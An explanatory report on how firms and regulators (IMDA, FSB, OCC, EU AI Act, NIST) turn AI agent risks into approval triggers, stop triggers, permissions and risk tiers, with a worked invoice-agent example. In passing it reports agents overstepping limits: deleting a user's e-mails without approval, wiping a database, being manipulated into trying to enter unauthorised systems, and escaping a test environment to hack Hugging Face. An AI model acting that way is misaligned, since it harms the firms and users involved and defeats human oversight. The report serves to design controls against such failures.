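# How firms and regulators turn AI agent risks into concrete operational thresholds

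## What an operational threshold for an AI agent is

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans and takes actions over several steps towards a goal. Firms use agents to write and run code, answer customers, update databases and pay bills. An operational threshold is a set value of a measurable quantity at which a specified person or system must take a specified action. A firm might decide that its agent must wait for a manager's approval before making any payment above €2,000, or that the agent must be shut down after ten failed transactions in an hour. Such rules are much older than AI. Banks have long limited how much a clerk may pay out alone, and factories have long stopped a production line when too many parts fail inspection.

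How much damage an agent can do depends on its action-space and its autonomy. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for firms from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), treats these two properties separately. Action-space is the set of actions that an agent's tools and permissions allow. An agent that can only read a supplier database cannot corrupt it, however badly it reasons. Autonomy is how far an agent decides for itself how to reach its goal, which depends on how detailed its instructions are and how closely people are involved.

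An agent's action-space and its autonomy can vary independently. IMDA gives the example of a software-engineering agent. In one configuration, the agent can browse the web and modify files, but a person approves each step, so its action-space is large and its autonomy small. In another, it can search and read any file as it sees fit but cannot change anything, so it has more autonomy and a smaller action-space. A firm can shrink the action-space by removing a tool or a permission, and reduce autonomy by writing a stricter procedure or adding a person to the process. That person may approve actions before they happen (human in the loop) or watch and be able to intervene (human on the loop).

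### Why an agent's error is different

When a chatbot misreads an invoice, a person may catch the mistake before acting on it, but an agent can send the wrong payment before anyone checks. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of the chairs of the International AI Safety Report, draws this contrast in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*. With a chatbot, he says, "the human is in the loop", while an agent can work on a problem for hours or days. The report expects agents to compound the reliability problems of language models, because greater autonomy makes it harder for people to step in before a failure causes harm, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

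AI agents sometimes act too fast for a supervisor to read a log and step in. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reported that the coding agent Cursor wiped one company's database in nine seconds.

A slower failure can cause damage through repetition. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a case that *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) traces to *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a special report from Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. A financial-services provider had given an agent read and write access to its billing databases to reconcile anomalies in the accounting ledger. The agent met a corrupted empty value, and the formatting tool it called to handle the record failed. The agent then retried in a loop, making more than 15,000 paid requests to other software in under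 an hour and disrupting live business transactions. No attacker was involved. The requests cost a little over $3 each on average, so a reviewer could have spotted the fault only from the number of requests and the running total, not from any single request.

Errors can also spread from one step to the next. In IMDA's example, a supply-chain agent invents an inventory figure, and the agent then orders too much or too little stock at every later step.

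### The five kinds of threshold

Firms have five kinds of threshold at their disposal, and all five have familiar counterparts outside AI.

| Kind | Definition | Everyday counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | A bound that software outside the model enforces, such as a spending cap or a missing permission | A prepaid card declines any purchase above its balance |
| Approval trigger | A condition under which the agent must wait for a person to approve an action | A cashier calls the manager before refunding more than €50 |
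| Stop trigger | A measured condition, such as an error count, at which a person or program pauses the agent or shuts it off | A phone locks after several wrong PINs |
| Release criterion | A test result that a model or agent must reach before a firm puts it into use | A learner passes a driving test before driving alone |
| Reporting threshold | The severity at which a firm must report an incident to senior management or an authority | A nursery rings the parents when a child's temperature passes 38°C |

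The words "outside the model" in the first definition matter because many people write an agent's limits into its prompt, the natural-language instructions that the model reads, where they can be lost. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told an open-source agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her e-mails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she agreed. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), this setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the instruction to wait apparently dropped out when the system compressed the mail to fit the model's working memory. The agent began deleting e-mails, and Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

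Yue had written an approval trigger, but nothing outside the model enforced it. If the agent had lacked permission to delete mail, it could not have done so even after losing the instruction. IMDA advises firms to block a forbidden tool with access controls instead of telling the agent not to use it, and to enforce approvals where they can through the system around the model, which engineers call a harness. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers build harnesses, finds that production harnesses cap the number of steps, the cost of each step and the running time. An organisation can also set cost ceilings in the harness that its projects cannot override.

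Approval triggers can be based on unusual behavior as well as money. One of IMDA's examples is a delivery agent that picks a route twice as long as the median, which is unusual enough to justify a person's attention even if the extra fuel costs little.

A stop trigger works best when it fires automatically. The ledger agent had no automatic cut-off, but the Singapore company Cyber Sierra built one into an agent that fills in security questionnaires for a large financial institution. Two automatic checks score each answer, and the agent revises it. If the answer has not passed both checks within three rounds, the software ends the attempt.

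Release criteria apply before the agent does any real work. IMDA recommends testing whether an agent completes its task accurately, asks for approval when the procedure requires it, and calls the right tools with the right inputs. Such a test becomes a threshold only once someone writes down the passing score. Reporting thresholds apply after something has gone wrong, when the firm must decide who needs to know.

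### From a feared harm to a number

An engineer cannot program the rule "high-risk actions need oversight," and an auditor cannot check it, because it does not specify which actions are high-risk or whether oversight means approving a payment beforehand or reading about it afterward. Almost any firm would agree to the rule, but two sensible managers could apply it in opposite ways and both believe they had complied.

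A programmer can turn the rule "Payments above €2,000 wait for approval" into code in an afternoon, and an auditor can count the payments that broke it. Writing such a rule takes several decisions. The firm starts with a harm it fears, here paying a false or mistaken invoice. It then picks a quantity it can measure before the harm occurs, such as the payment amount. It sets a value, €2,000, and an action, holding the payment. Finally, it names an owner, such as the accounts-payable manager, who releases or rejects held payments. The rule above omits the owner and what happens when the owner is unavailable. IMDA advises denying the action by default if no approver can be reached. A complete version would be: "Any payment above €2,000 waits until the accounts-payable manager approves it, and if the manager does not respond, the agent does not pay."

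The choice of what to measure deserves more thought than it usually gets. A payment's size is an imperfect measure of harm, since most large invoices are genuine and some small ones are not. The firm could instead hold every payment to a bank account it has never paid before, or every invoice without a matching purchase order. With the ledger agent, a limit on requests per hour would have been triggered, but a limit on the price of a single request would not.

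Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, has built a complete operational threshold for the agent that runs its monthly payroll, which IMDA describes as a case study. Before each run, the human-resources director issues a digital credential that caps the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential, blocks any that fall outside it and records the attempt. The quantity in this threshold is the total transfer, the value changes each month, the action on a breach is a block, and the owner is the director.

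A precise threshold has drawbacks. A fraudster who learns of the €2,000 rule will send invoices for €1,950. An auditor can check that the firm kept to its rule, but this doesn't show whether €2,000 was a sensible figure. Judging that requires the firm to have already stated how much it is prepared to lose.

### Risk appetite and risk tolerance

Risk managers define acceptable risk at two levels. Risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk a firm's board is willing to take. It is broad and often has no number. Risk tolerance is the largest loss or failure rate the firm accepts for a particular activity.

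*Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, pairs appetite statements with tolerances in made-up examples. In its appetite statement, a global retailer says that customers associate it with reliability, so it must minimize disruptions to its websites. The matching tolerance allows regional managers to permit outages of up to four hours for no more than 5% of customers. A university expects to lose some student laptops but has no appetite for losing sensitive data, so it tolerates the loss or theft of up to 10% of the laptops as long as nobody is allowed to store sensitive data on them. In each pair the tolerance is more specific than the appetite statement, which NIST says should always be the case.

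The terms for thresholds vary. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, wrote its *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) with large banks in mind. The document avoids the term "risk tolerance" because its meaning varies slightly from one author to another. It instead uses "risk limits" for the quantitative measures that divide a firm's overall risk appetite among its business lines and types of risk. It advises that limits should be specific and measurable, and that a firm should not simply copy them from its peers or default to whatever the regulator requires.

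Operational thresholds are the rules on amounts, counts and rates that keep losses within a tolerance. They are needed because software cannot act on the tolerance directly. If a finance department has a tolerance of €100,000 for mistaken payments, for example, the loss has already happened by the time anyone measures it.

### Who sets the thresholds

Three parties set operational thresholds. An authority, such as a regulator or legislature, can forbid a use outright, demand human oversight or require firms to report serious incidents. The model developer, which trains the model that agents are built on, decides what test results the model must reach before release, usually without knowing whether a customer will use it to pay invoices or summarise meetings. The deploying firm, which puts the agent to work, sets most of the figures in daily use because only it knows its invoices, its suppliers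 and how much it can afford to lose.

The deploying firm divides the work further. Under the Financial Stability Board's principles, the board of directors approves the risk appetite, and the chief executive, risk and finance officers translate it into constraints for each business line. IMDA likewise assigns boards and senior executives to define what agents may be used for and how problems escalate, and product teams to build, test and monitor the agents. IMDA also suggests letting users whose agents shop for them set the amount above which the agent must ask them first, in addition to the firm's own limits.

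A company that builds an agent on its own model and uses it in its own offices is both developer and deployer. IMDA holds that an organisation deploying an agent remains accountable for what the agent does, even if it bought the agent from a supplier. If the contract leaves gaps, IMDA says the organisation should reconsider whether the deployment fits its risk tolerance.

### An invoice agent as a worked example

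A hypothetical firm uses an accounts-payable agent to read supplier invoices, check them against orders and pay them. All the figures that follow are invented. The agent handles 1,000 invoices in an eight-hour day, or about one every 29 seconds. Of these, 700 are for less than €2,000 and average €600. When the agent pays the wrong amount or the wrong party, the firm recovers half the money. The board tolerates a net loss of €100,000 from one event, where an event is a single fault, however many payments it affects.

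If the firm recovers half of every wrong payment, a net loss of €100,000 corresponds to €200,000 paid in error. Suppose the firm adopts the €2,000 approval trigger. The 700 smaller invoices, which total €420,000 a day, are then paid without prior review. A fault that corrupted all of them for one full day would cost the firm €210,000 after recoveries, more than twice what the board tolerates, and none of those payments would set off the trigger.

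## What regulators ask firms to do about AI agents

The firm in the invoice example chose its €2,000 approval trigger itself. Singapore's IMDA and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) consultation draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) both recommend that a person approve an agent's larger payments, but neither specifies an amount. Authorities also describe tests, stop mechanisms and incident reports in some detail, but leave the firm to choose the value at which each takes effect.

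### Which texts bind firms

Most official texts that discuss agents by name are voluntary. The FSB published its draft report on 10 June 2026 and the final version on 15 October. The draft offers banks, insurers and other financial firms a "menu" of 12 practices, which the FSB says it does not intend as an international standard. Under the FSB's charter, none of its decisions creates legal obligations. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes the final report as voluntary too, and says firms may adapt it to their size, complexity and exposure to AI risk. The report may still influence firms in practice, because the FSB coordinates the work of national financial authorities, and a supervisor who knows the list can ask a bank why it has no approval triggers.

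IMDA's framework is also voluntary, and it applies to organisations in any industry that deploy agents. Version 1.5, from May 2026, incorporates comments from more than 60 companies on the first version, and IMDA expects to keep revising the framework.

In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. Its April 2026 guidance on how banks check the quantitative models behind decisions such as lending excludes generative and agentic models. On 4 November, the OCC addressed agents in a bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026), and a framework for bank examiners. Citing an executive order of October 2026, the OCC uses "Super Intelligence" to mean the technologies that US law had called artificial intelligence, rather than only machines far cleverer than people. The term therefore covers a bank's invoice agent.

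The OCC wrote the framework for bank examiners, and most of its sentences about controls use "could" or "may". Under the framework, banks should handle the risks of these systems through their existing risk management. Examiners should not treat the systems as a separate category of risk, and banks do not have to define a separate risk appetite for them. A bank with an invoice agent, for example, can set one tolerance for mistaken payments that covers both its clerks and the agent, or set a separate one for the agent.

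The EU AI Act is binding, and a company that breaks its rules on high-risk systems faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act does not mention AI agents, but the high-risk rules apply to an agent that does one of the jobs the Act lists, such as judging a person's creditworthiness or screening job applicants. Paying supplier invoices is not on the list. The rules would therefore cover a bank's agent that rejects a customer for a €500 loan, but not the hypothetical firm's agent, even if it spent €420,000 a day without review.

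Timing also weakens the Act. When it passed in 2024, most of its high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses, partly because the technical standards that companies would follow were not ready.

NIST, the US standards institute, also has a general *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023). It is voluntary and helps organisations rank their risks. NIST explicitly declines to prescribe a level of risk tolerance, which it expects to depend on the organisation and the laws and norms that apply to it. A bank that wants a figure therefore has to look to its regulator, which leaves the decision to the bank's own board. The FSB's June draft cites NIST's 2026 work on agents as an example of best practice that organisations are still developing.

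### Limits on what an agent may do

The guidance is most specific about permissions. The FSB's draft advises firms to list the actions an agent may never take and to give each agent, and any agents working under it, only the access its task requires. For payments, it suggests keeping the agent out of the payment system, so a person executes each transaction. The invoice agent would read invoices, match them to orders and prepare payments, but could not send any money. The draft also suggests giving each agent its own identifier, so the firm can tell from its records which agent did what.

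Rules about permissions don't need a number, because an agent either has a permission or doesn't. An authority can recommend removing one without knowing a firm's turnover. This is probably why texts that are vague about amounts are specific about permissions.

Permissions have become harder to define, however. IMDA distinguishes agents confined to a sandbox (a sealed test environment) from those that can reach a company's internal systems and those that can reach outside services. It also distinguishes read access from write access. These categories work well when an agent has a short list of tools. But a computer-use agent has one tool, a computer with a browser, and can use it to do almost anything a person could do there. Denying this agent a payment tool achieves little if it can open the bank's website.

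Agents can also try to exceed the limits that firms set for them. DIGIT describes a case study in the FSB's final report in which a large life insurer found that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files. The insurer found both problems in testing, before any customer was affected.

The OCC advises banks to decide which AI agents need the tightest limits by looking at what could go wrong rather than how advanced the technology is. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The OCC says that a bank's "control intensity could increase" with the potential consequences of a failure, and it gives an illustrative method for sorting agents into tiers. The principle itself does not specify how much control a given level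 of consequence requires.

For payments, the FSB draft recommends approval for large transactions, restricted access to payment systems and a record of what the agent did. It does not mention a cap on the total an agent may pay out in an hour or a day. A firm that adopted only the approval rule would, like the invoice firm, remain exposed to a run of small mistaken payments.

### Approval above an unnamed amount

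The FSB's draft recommends "human approval or dual authorisation for transactions above a certain value". Dual authorisation, which banks have long used for large transfers, requires two people to agree. The draft advises particular care with transactions that involve customers' money. It also recommends approval for other high-risk actions and for any step outside the agent's original task.

IMDA places the same idea on a scale of four levels of human involvement:

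- The agent proposes and a person approves every action.
- The agent and a person work together, and the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as making a payment or writing to a database.
- The agent mostly works alone, but it must get a person's consent when something fails or the stakes are high, for instance before it deletes a database or pays out more than "a predefined amount".
- The agent works alone and a person observes, perhaps auditing its actions afterward.

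The choice between the middle two levels greatly affects how many payments the invoice firm must review. At the second level, a person approves all 1,000 payments a day, or one every 29 seconds. At the third, with the amount set at €2,000, a person approves 300, or one every 96 seconds. Setting it at €500 would bring the workload closer to that of the second level, while €50,000 might leave almost nothing to approve, effectively putting the firm at the fourth level. IMDA's wording covers all of these cases, so two firms could set amounts that differ by a factor of 100 and both truthfully report that they follow the framework.

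IMDA lists factors that affect an agent's risk but leaves firms to calculate their own thresholds. The factors are the scope of the agent's actions, whether anyone can reverse them, and the agent's autonomy. Version 1.5 adds the complexity of the system and the use of other companies' products. IMDA also concedes that continuous human oversight of every agent becomes impractical at scale. Reversibility directly affects the trigger amount. If the invoice firm could recover 90% of a mistaken payment instead of half, a wrong payment of €10,000 would cost it €1,000, the same as a wrong payment of €2,000 costs it now. On that reasoning alone, it could raise the trigger fivefold.

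### How the FSB's advice changed between June and October

The FSB took comments on its draft until 22 July, including a letter from an industry group, the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), and then strengthened its advice on agents. *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, reports that the final version calls for more intensive human oversight in higher-risk uses. It also asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval.

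The FSB attributed the change to the feedback, financial firms' growing interest in agents and the distinct risks agents bring. In July, between the two versions, an OpenAI agent had also given cause for concern by escaping a controlled test environment and hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The draft had already warned that the risks of autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed", as quoted in The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026).

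The June draft also mentioned triggers, but for switching from one form of oversight to another, for instance from watching an agent to approving its actions. It advised firms to define these triggers using performance metrics or requests from users. Approval above a certain value appeared elsewhere, in a list of steps that some financial firms take. In October the FSB made triggers for approval a separate recommendation.

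The October recommendation is firmer than the June example but less concrete for a firm writing a rule. The June example gave a quantity to measure (the size of the transaction) and an action (approval by one or two people). "Risk-based triggers" supplies the action but leaves the firm to choose both the quantity and the value that triggers it. The firm can then pick a better measure than size, such as whether it has paid the account before. But it could also satisfy the October recommendation with a trigger so high that it almost never fires, as long as the trigger was clear and the firm could point to some assessment of risk behind it.

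The FSB also dropped a suggestion in its draft that firms with many agents adapt their human-resources controls for the agents and treat them as "synthetic employees". In the final report, it instead tells firms to recognise that "AI agents do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

The comparison with employees was useful because a company already knows how to give a new employee a manager, a job description, a spending limit and a set of passwords, and how to take them all back when the employee leaves. An agent needs much the same. But a clerk's spending limit is safe partly because people are slow and notice odd things, and a firm that copies the limit for an agent loses these unwritten safeguards. A clerk who may approve invoices up to €2,000 gets through a limited number in a day, and would probably become suspicious if forty suppliers changed their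 bank details on the same morning, whereas an agent with the same limit may pay all forty.

### Tests without a passing score

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a numerical threshold. Article 9(8) requires the provider of a high-risk system to test it, before putting it on the market or into service, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. For example, the metric might be the share of loan applications that the system assesses wrongly, and the threshold might be 1%, but the Act does not specify either. Article 9 also requires the provider to reduce the remaining risk until it is "judged to be acceptable", without defining an acceptable level.

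The word "prior" still matters because a company that chooses its passing score after seeing the results can always pass. If it has to write the score down first, it may fail, and an authority can later compare the score with the result. The duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name. A bank that builds a credit-scoring agent for its own use is both the provider and the user, so it has to set the thresholds itself.

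The FSB's draft includes a looser release criterion. It advises firms to limit an agent's contact with outside systems, data and other agents until they are "confident" that it can interact safely. To gain that confidence, it suggests measures such as having staff try to coax the agent into breaking its rules, and testing how it behaves with other agents before and after release. But it does not say how many attempts the agent should withstand, so one bank might be confident after 20 failed attempts and another only after 20,000.

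IMDA recommends releasing agents gradually and monitoring them throughout, because nobody can foresee every risk. The invoice firm might start with one supplier, then expand to ten, then to all of them. It would need to decide how many errors are acceptable for each expansion.

A firm that buys an agent from a supplier still has to work out how to use it safely. Suppliers often publish documents that describe how a model or system works, what data went into it and where it tends to fail. The FSB's draft says these documents may not cover how a financial firm can fit the product safely into its own operations, including what constraints to place on it. For example, if a supplier reports that its agent reads 99% of invoices correctly, whether that is good enough depends on the size of the buyer's invoices and what happens to the other 1%.

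### Stop buttons and the people who watch

Several of the texts call for a way to stop an agent but give much less detail on when to use it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that a human overseer can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. Under the Act, oversight should match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. One form of oversight in the FSB's draft is a "kill switch" that can shut an agent down completely or hand its work back to people in stages.

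A stop button lets someone halt an agent but doesn't set the point at which they should, such as the tenth failed payment. NIST's general framework goes a little further by advising organisations to cease deployment safely when severe harm is occurring or significant harm is imminent. This condition is vague, and by the time a firm can be sure that severe harm is occurring, the agent may have finished its work.

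The FSB's draft describes some conditions that software could measure continuously. A system might call in a person when it has low confidence in its answer, when its accuracy falls below a set level, when a customer seems frustrated or when there are more requests than it can handle. To turn these conditions into thresholds, the firm would still have to decide what counts as low confidence and how far accuracy may fall.

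The one exact figure in Article 14 applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Lawmakers could fix this number because the right number does not depend much on who runs the system. A wrongful arrest is as serious in a small town as in a capital, whereas a mistaken payment of €2,000 could be a crisis for a corner shop but barely matter to a bank.

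Authorities also worry that people will approve whatever an agent proposes. In its draft, the FSB advises firms to look for staff who consistently accept an agent's recommendations without changes, and to reward careful review. It also says the people who monitor an agent should not be the ones who built it. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers override an agent and how quickly they respond.

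These measures are sensible but hard to turn into a limit. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the larger invoices is false. A reviewer who checks 300 a day will see a false one about every three days, so even a perfect reviewer will often approve everything for days in a row. A rule that flagged anyone with an approval rate above 99% would therefore flag careful reviewers as well as careless ones. Response times are more informative, because someone who approves a €40,000 invoice in two seconds has not read it.

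### Escalation and tolerable disruption

The FSB's draft is more specific about who is responsible for an agent than about when to escalate a problem. Firms should record which staff are responsible for an agent at each stage of its life, and remain accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring. They should also join arrangements for sharing information with other firms about AI incidents, near-misses and unusual performance. The draft doesn't specify how severe a near-miss must be before a firm should share it, so a firm could report every failed payment or only major failures.

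The draft also advises firms to rehearse for disruption, and describes a library of "severe but plausible" test scenarios that a group of UK authorities and financial firms maintains. In one scenario from the 2026 edition, an attacker uses generative and agentic AI to get around a firm's internal controls, creates staff accounts and uses them for data theft, fraud and unauthorised transactions. Firms use such tests to see whether their critical operations stay within an agreed tolerance for disruption.

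In the UK that tolerance is a legal requirement. Since March 2022 the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority have required banks, insurers and some other financial firms to set an "impact tolerance" for each important service they provide to customers. This is the greatest disruption the firm considers tolerable, expressed at least partly as a length of time. Firms choose the number of hours themselves, but they must write it down, justify it and test whether they could stay within it.

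The rule predates today's agents and covers them only indirectly. If an agent that handles customers' payments fails, the outage counts, but if it keeps working and pays the wrong people, there is no outage and the tolerance may not capture the loss. Paying the firm's own suppliers would usually fall outside the rule, because it protects services to outside customers. Even so, the rule shows that a regulator can require firms to set a numerical limit without choosing it for them. Article 9(8) of the AI Act takes the same approach to tests.

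The table sets out the legal force of each text, what it contains and the figure that a firm would have to supply.

| Text | Does it bind firms? | Limits, approval and escalation | Figure left to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSB draft, June 2026 | No | Prohibited actions, minimum permissions, one or two approvals for larger transactions, a kill switch, sharing of incident information | The "certain value" of a transaction, the accuracy at which oversight changes, the severity of a shareable incident |
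| FSB final report, October 2026 | No | Clear, risk-based triggers for approval and more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses | The quantity behind each trigger and its value |
| OCC examiner framework, November 2026 | No, it guides examiners | Controls that could tighten as the consequences of failure grow | The size of consequence that calls for tighter control, and any separate risk appetite |
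| IMDA framework, version 1.5, May 2026 | No | Four levels of human involvement, with approval at critical steps | The "predefined amount" of a payment |
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 14 | Yes, for high-risk uses once the rules apply | Tests against thresholds set in advance, and human overseers who can stop the system | The metric, the passing score and the acceptable remaining risk |
| NIST *AI Risk Management Framework*, 2023 | No | Ranking of risks, and a safe halt when harm is severe or imminent | Risk tolerance |
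| UK impact-tolerance rules, in force since 2022 | Yes, for banks, insurers and some other financial firms | A stated limit on disruption to each important service, with tests against it | The length of disruption |

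## Sorting agents into risk tiers

A firm with one agent can set payment limits and acceptable error rates for that agent alone, but a firm with 200 would have to debate them 200 times, so it usually sorts its agents into risk tiers first. A risk tier is a class of agents that receive the same controls because their potential for harm is similar. The tier determines which permissions an agent may hold, how closely people watch it, which tests it must pass and who approves its release.

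Banks and their supervisors already use tiers. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that the umbrella group for state banking agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, had published risk tiers that examiners may use. In an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), Michael Hsu, who ran the OCC as acting comptroller until February 2025, listed tiering among the practices of leading institutions and noted that they typically treat consumer-facing AI as higher risk. That practice would miss the invoice agent, which deals only with suppliers.

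An agent's risk tier can determine how much testing it needs. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes three tiers for agents at financial firms, with Tier 1 the most dangerous. A Tier 1 agent must be tested with prompt-injection attacks (hidden instructions in material it reads) and with extreme values in every input to its tools. The tests must also collect at least 500 samples of its written reasoning as a baseline for detecting later changes in its behavior. A Tier 3 agent needs only 50 samples and a check on the overall pattern of its outputs.

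### What makes one agent riskier than another

IMDA sorts its risk factors into those that make a failure worse and those that make it more likely. The first group includes the scope and reversibility of an agent's actions, the task's tolerance of error, and the agent's access to sensitive data. The second includes autonomy, complex tasks, interacting agents, and suppliers whose workings the firm can't inspect. Access to outside systems is in both groups because an agent connected to another company's software can leak data to it or overload it with requests, and can also read text that an attacker has planted there.

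The OCC's factors overlap heavily with these. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) includes among them the consequence of the decision, reversibility, the effect on customers and finances, autonomy, the sensitivity of the data and the scope of the agent's permissions. The OCC adds explainability, provenance (where the system and its data came from) and interdependencies with other systems. A bank may assess each use before deployment and again after a material change.

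The table applies the main factors to the invoice agent and to a hypothetical agent that researches and drafts internal memos.

| Factor | Accounts-payable agent | Internal drafting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence of an error | The firm pays the wrong amount or the wrong party | A colleague reads a poor memo |
| Reversibility | The firm recovers half the money | The author deletes the draft |
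| Data | Suppliers' bank details | Internal files |
| Outside systems | Invoices from outsiders, a company register, the bank | None |
| Autonomy | Pays 700 of 1,000 invoices a day without review | Researches and writes alone |
| Complexity of the task | Low: read, match, pay | High: open-ended research and writing |

The drafting agent has the harder task and probably needs the better model, but it is the safer of the two. The OCC makes the same point about a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions. An agent's sophistication mostly affects how often it errs, while its permissions determine how much harm an error does. A drafting model that gets one memo in ten wrong wastes some of its readers' time. A rules-based program that gets one invoice in a thousand wrong makes a mistaken payment every day, and if someone has entered a supplier's bank account incorrectly, it will pay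 the wrong account every time.

A bank that put its most advanced models in the top tier would therefore assign its best reviewers to memos. The OCC suggests classifying by human oversight and "transfer of agency" (how much of the decision passes from a person to the machine), as well as by the consequences of a failure.

### How three companies classify

Dayos, a Singapore company that automates office work, has the most detailed scheme among IMDA's case studies. It replaced its IT help-desk software with an agent in 45 days, saving $121,000 a year in licence fees. Before launch, it scored every type of request on how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Tier 1 is the lowest risk, the reverse of Narayanan and Nagaraj's numbering.

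| Dayos tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status questions | Resolve the request with the user; a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| 2 | 30% | Changes to the chart of accounts, failed connections between programs | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Software releases, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

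Dayos assigns risk tiers to tasks, so the same agent works under different rules depending on the request. This suits a general-purpose agent better than a single tier would. A tier based on the help-desk agent's most dangerous request would stop it from doing anything, while one based on its most common request would let it release software unsupervised.

Dayos's rating of access requests as fully reversible looks doubtful, however. An administrator can revoke access in seconds, but someone who has already read the payroll file will still know what it said. A firm should ask whether it can reverse the harm as well as the action.

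The drugmaker MSD sorts whole agents into five levels of agency, taking account of their permissions, data and human oversight. Agents at the lower levels get a light review, and those in the middle go through the company's existing AI impact assessment. Higher levels require a review by the team responsible for its overall systems architecture, with testing where appropriate. MSD is building software to enforce its policies while agents run, and it won't enable the highest levels until that software is in place. By default, it also confines agents that come with a supplier's product to that product, because the supplier may not have tested them elsewhere.

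OCBC, a Singapore bank, reports no tiers or scores. Its private-banking subsidiary uses agents to read clients' tax filings, company reports and property documents and to draft a memo on the source of each client's wealth. The agents can't start work on their own or make a decision, and a person checks the result. The system only drafts, but it handles confidential data, and a mistake the reviewer missed could help a money launderer open an account. The OCC's example of a low-risk agent covers only internal drafting assistance, and a firm shouldn't extend it to every agent that only writes.

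### Scoring an agent

Narayanan and Nagaraj turn some of these factors into a number. Impact, *I*, runs from 1 for an agent that only looks up information to 10 for one that can trade or grant credit without a person's confirmation. An agent whose recommendations inform an important human decision rates 5. Autonomy, *A*, runs from 1 to 5:

1. A person approves every action.
2. A person may intervene before a time limit, after which the action goes ahead.
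3. A person reviews the logs daily.
4. The agent escalates exceptions, and nobody reviews routine actions.
5. Nobody reviews individual actions.

The third quantity, *T*, adds up the agent's tools. A tool that reads internal data counts 0.5, one that reads outside data 1, one that makes reversible changes 2.5 and one that makes irreversible changes, such as a wire transfer, 5. The total stops at 20. The risk score is then:

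R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

The highest possible score is 38. Agents that score 28.5 or more go into Tier 1, those that score 15.2 or more go into Tier 2, and the rest go into Tier 3.

Suppose the invoice agent rates 9 for impact, just below an agent that trades. It rates 4 for autonomy because it escalates payments above €2,000 and makes the rest without review. It has five tools: the invoice inbox (0.5), purchase orders (0.5), an outside company register (1), draft entries in the ledger (2.5) and payments (5). These add up to 9.5, so the agent's score is 0.6 × 36 + 0.4 × 9.5 = 25.4, which puts it in Tier 2. The drafting agent rates 2 for impact and 4 for autonomy. With two tools for reading internal files and one for saving drafts, it scores 6.2.

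| Agent and change | I | A | T | R | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts-payable agent | 9 | 4 | 9.5 | 25.4 | 2 |
| Impact one point higher | 10 | 4 | 9.5 | 27.8 | 2 |
| Impact one point lower | 8 | 4 | 9.5 | 23.0 | 2 |
| Autonomy one point higher | 9 | 5 | 9.5 | 30.8 | 1 |
| Autonomy one point lower | 9 | 3 | 9.5 | 20.0 | 2 |
| Drafting agent | 2 | 4 | 3.5 | 6.2 | 3 |
| Impact one point higher | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 8.6 | 3 |
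| Autonomy one point higher | 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 7.4 | 3 |

The formula multiplies the autonomy and impact ratings together, so an extra point of autonomy adds 5.4 to the invoice agent's score, while an extra point of impact adds only 2.4. If the firm removed its €2,000 approval trigger, the agent would move into Tier 1. The drafting agent would stay in Tier 3 if either of its ratings changed by one point.

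### Where the scores mislead

The ratings are ranks, and multiplying ranks can give misleading results. An impact of 8 is worse than an impact of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. An agent with an impact of 10 and an autonomy of 2 scores 20, as does an agent with an impact of 4 and an autonomy of 5. If a failure of the first would cost €5 million and a failure of the second €20,000, the first would have to fail 250 times less often for the two risks to be equal, and the ratings are no evidence that it does. The same objection applies to risk matrices, the coloured grids on which many firms multiply a severity score by a likelihood score. A firm can detect the problem by estimating losses in money for a few agents with similar scores. If the estimates differ by a factor of 100, it should classify its high-impact agents by estimated loss instead.

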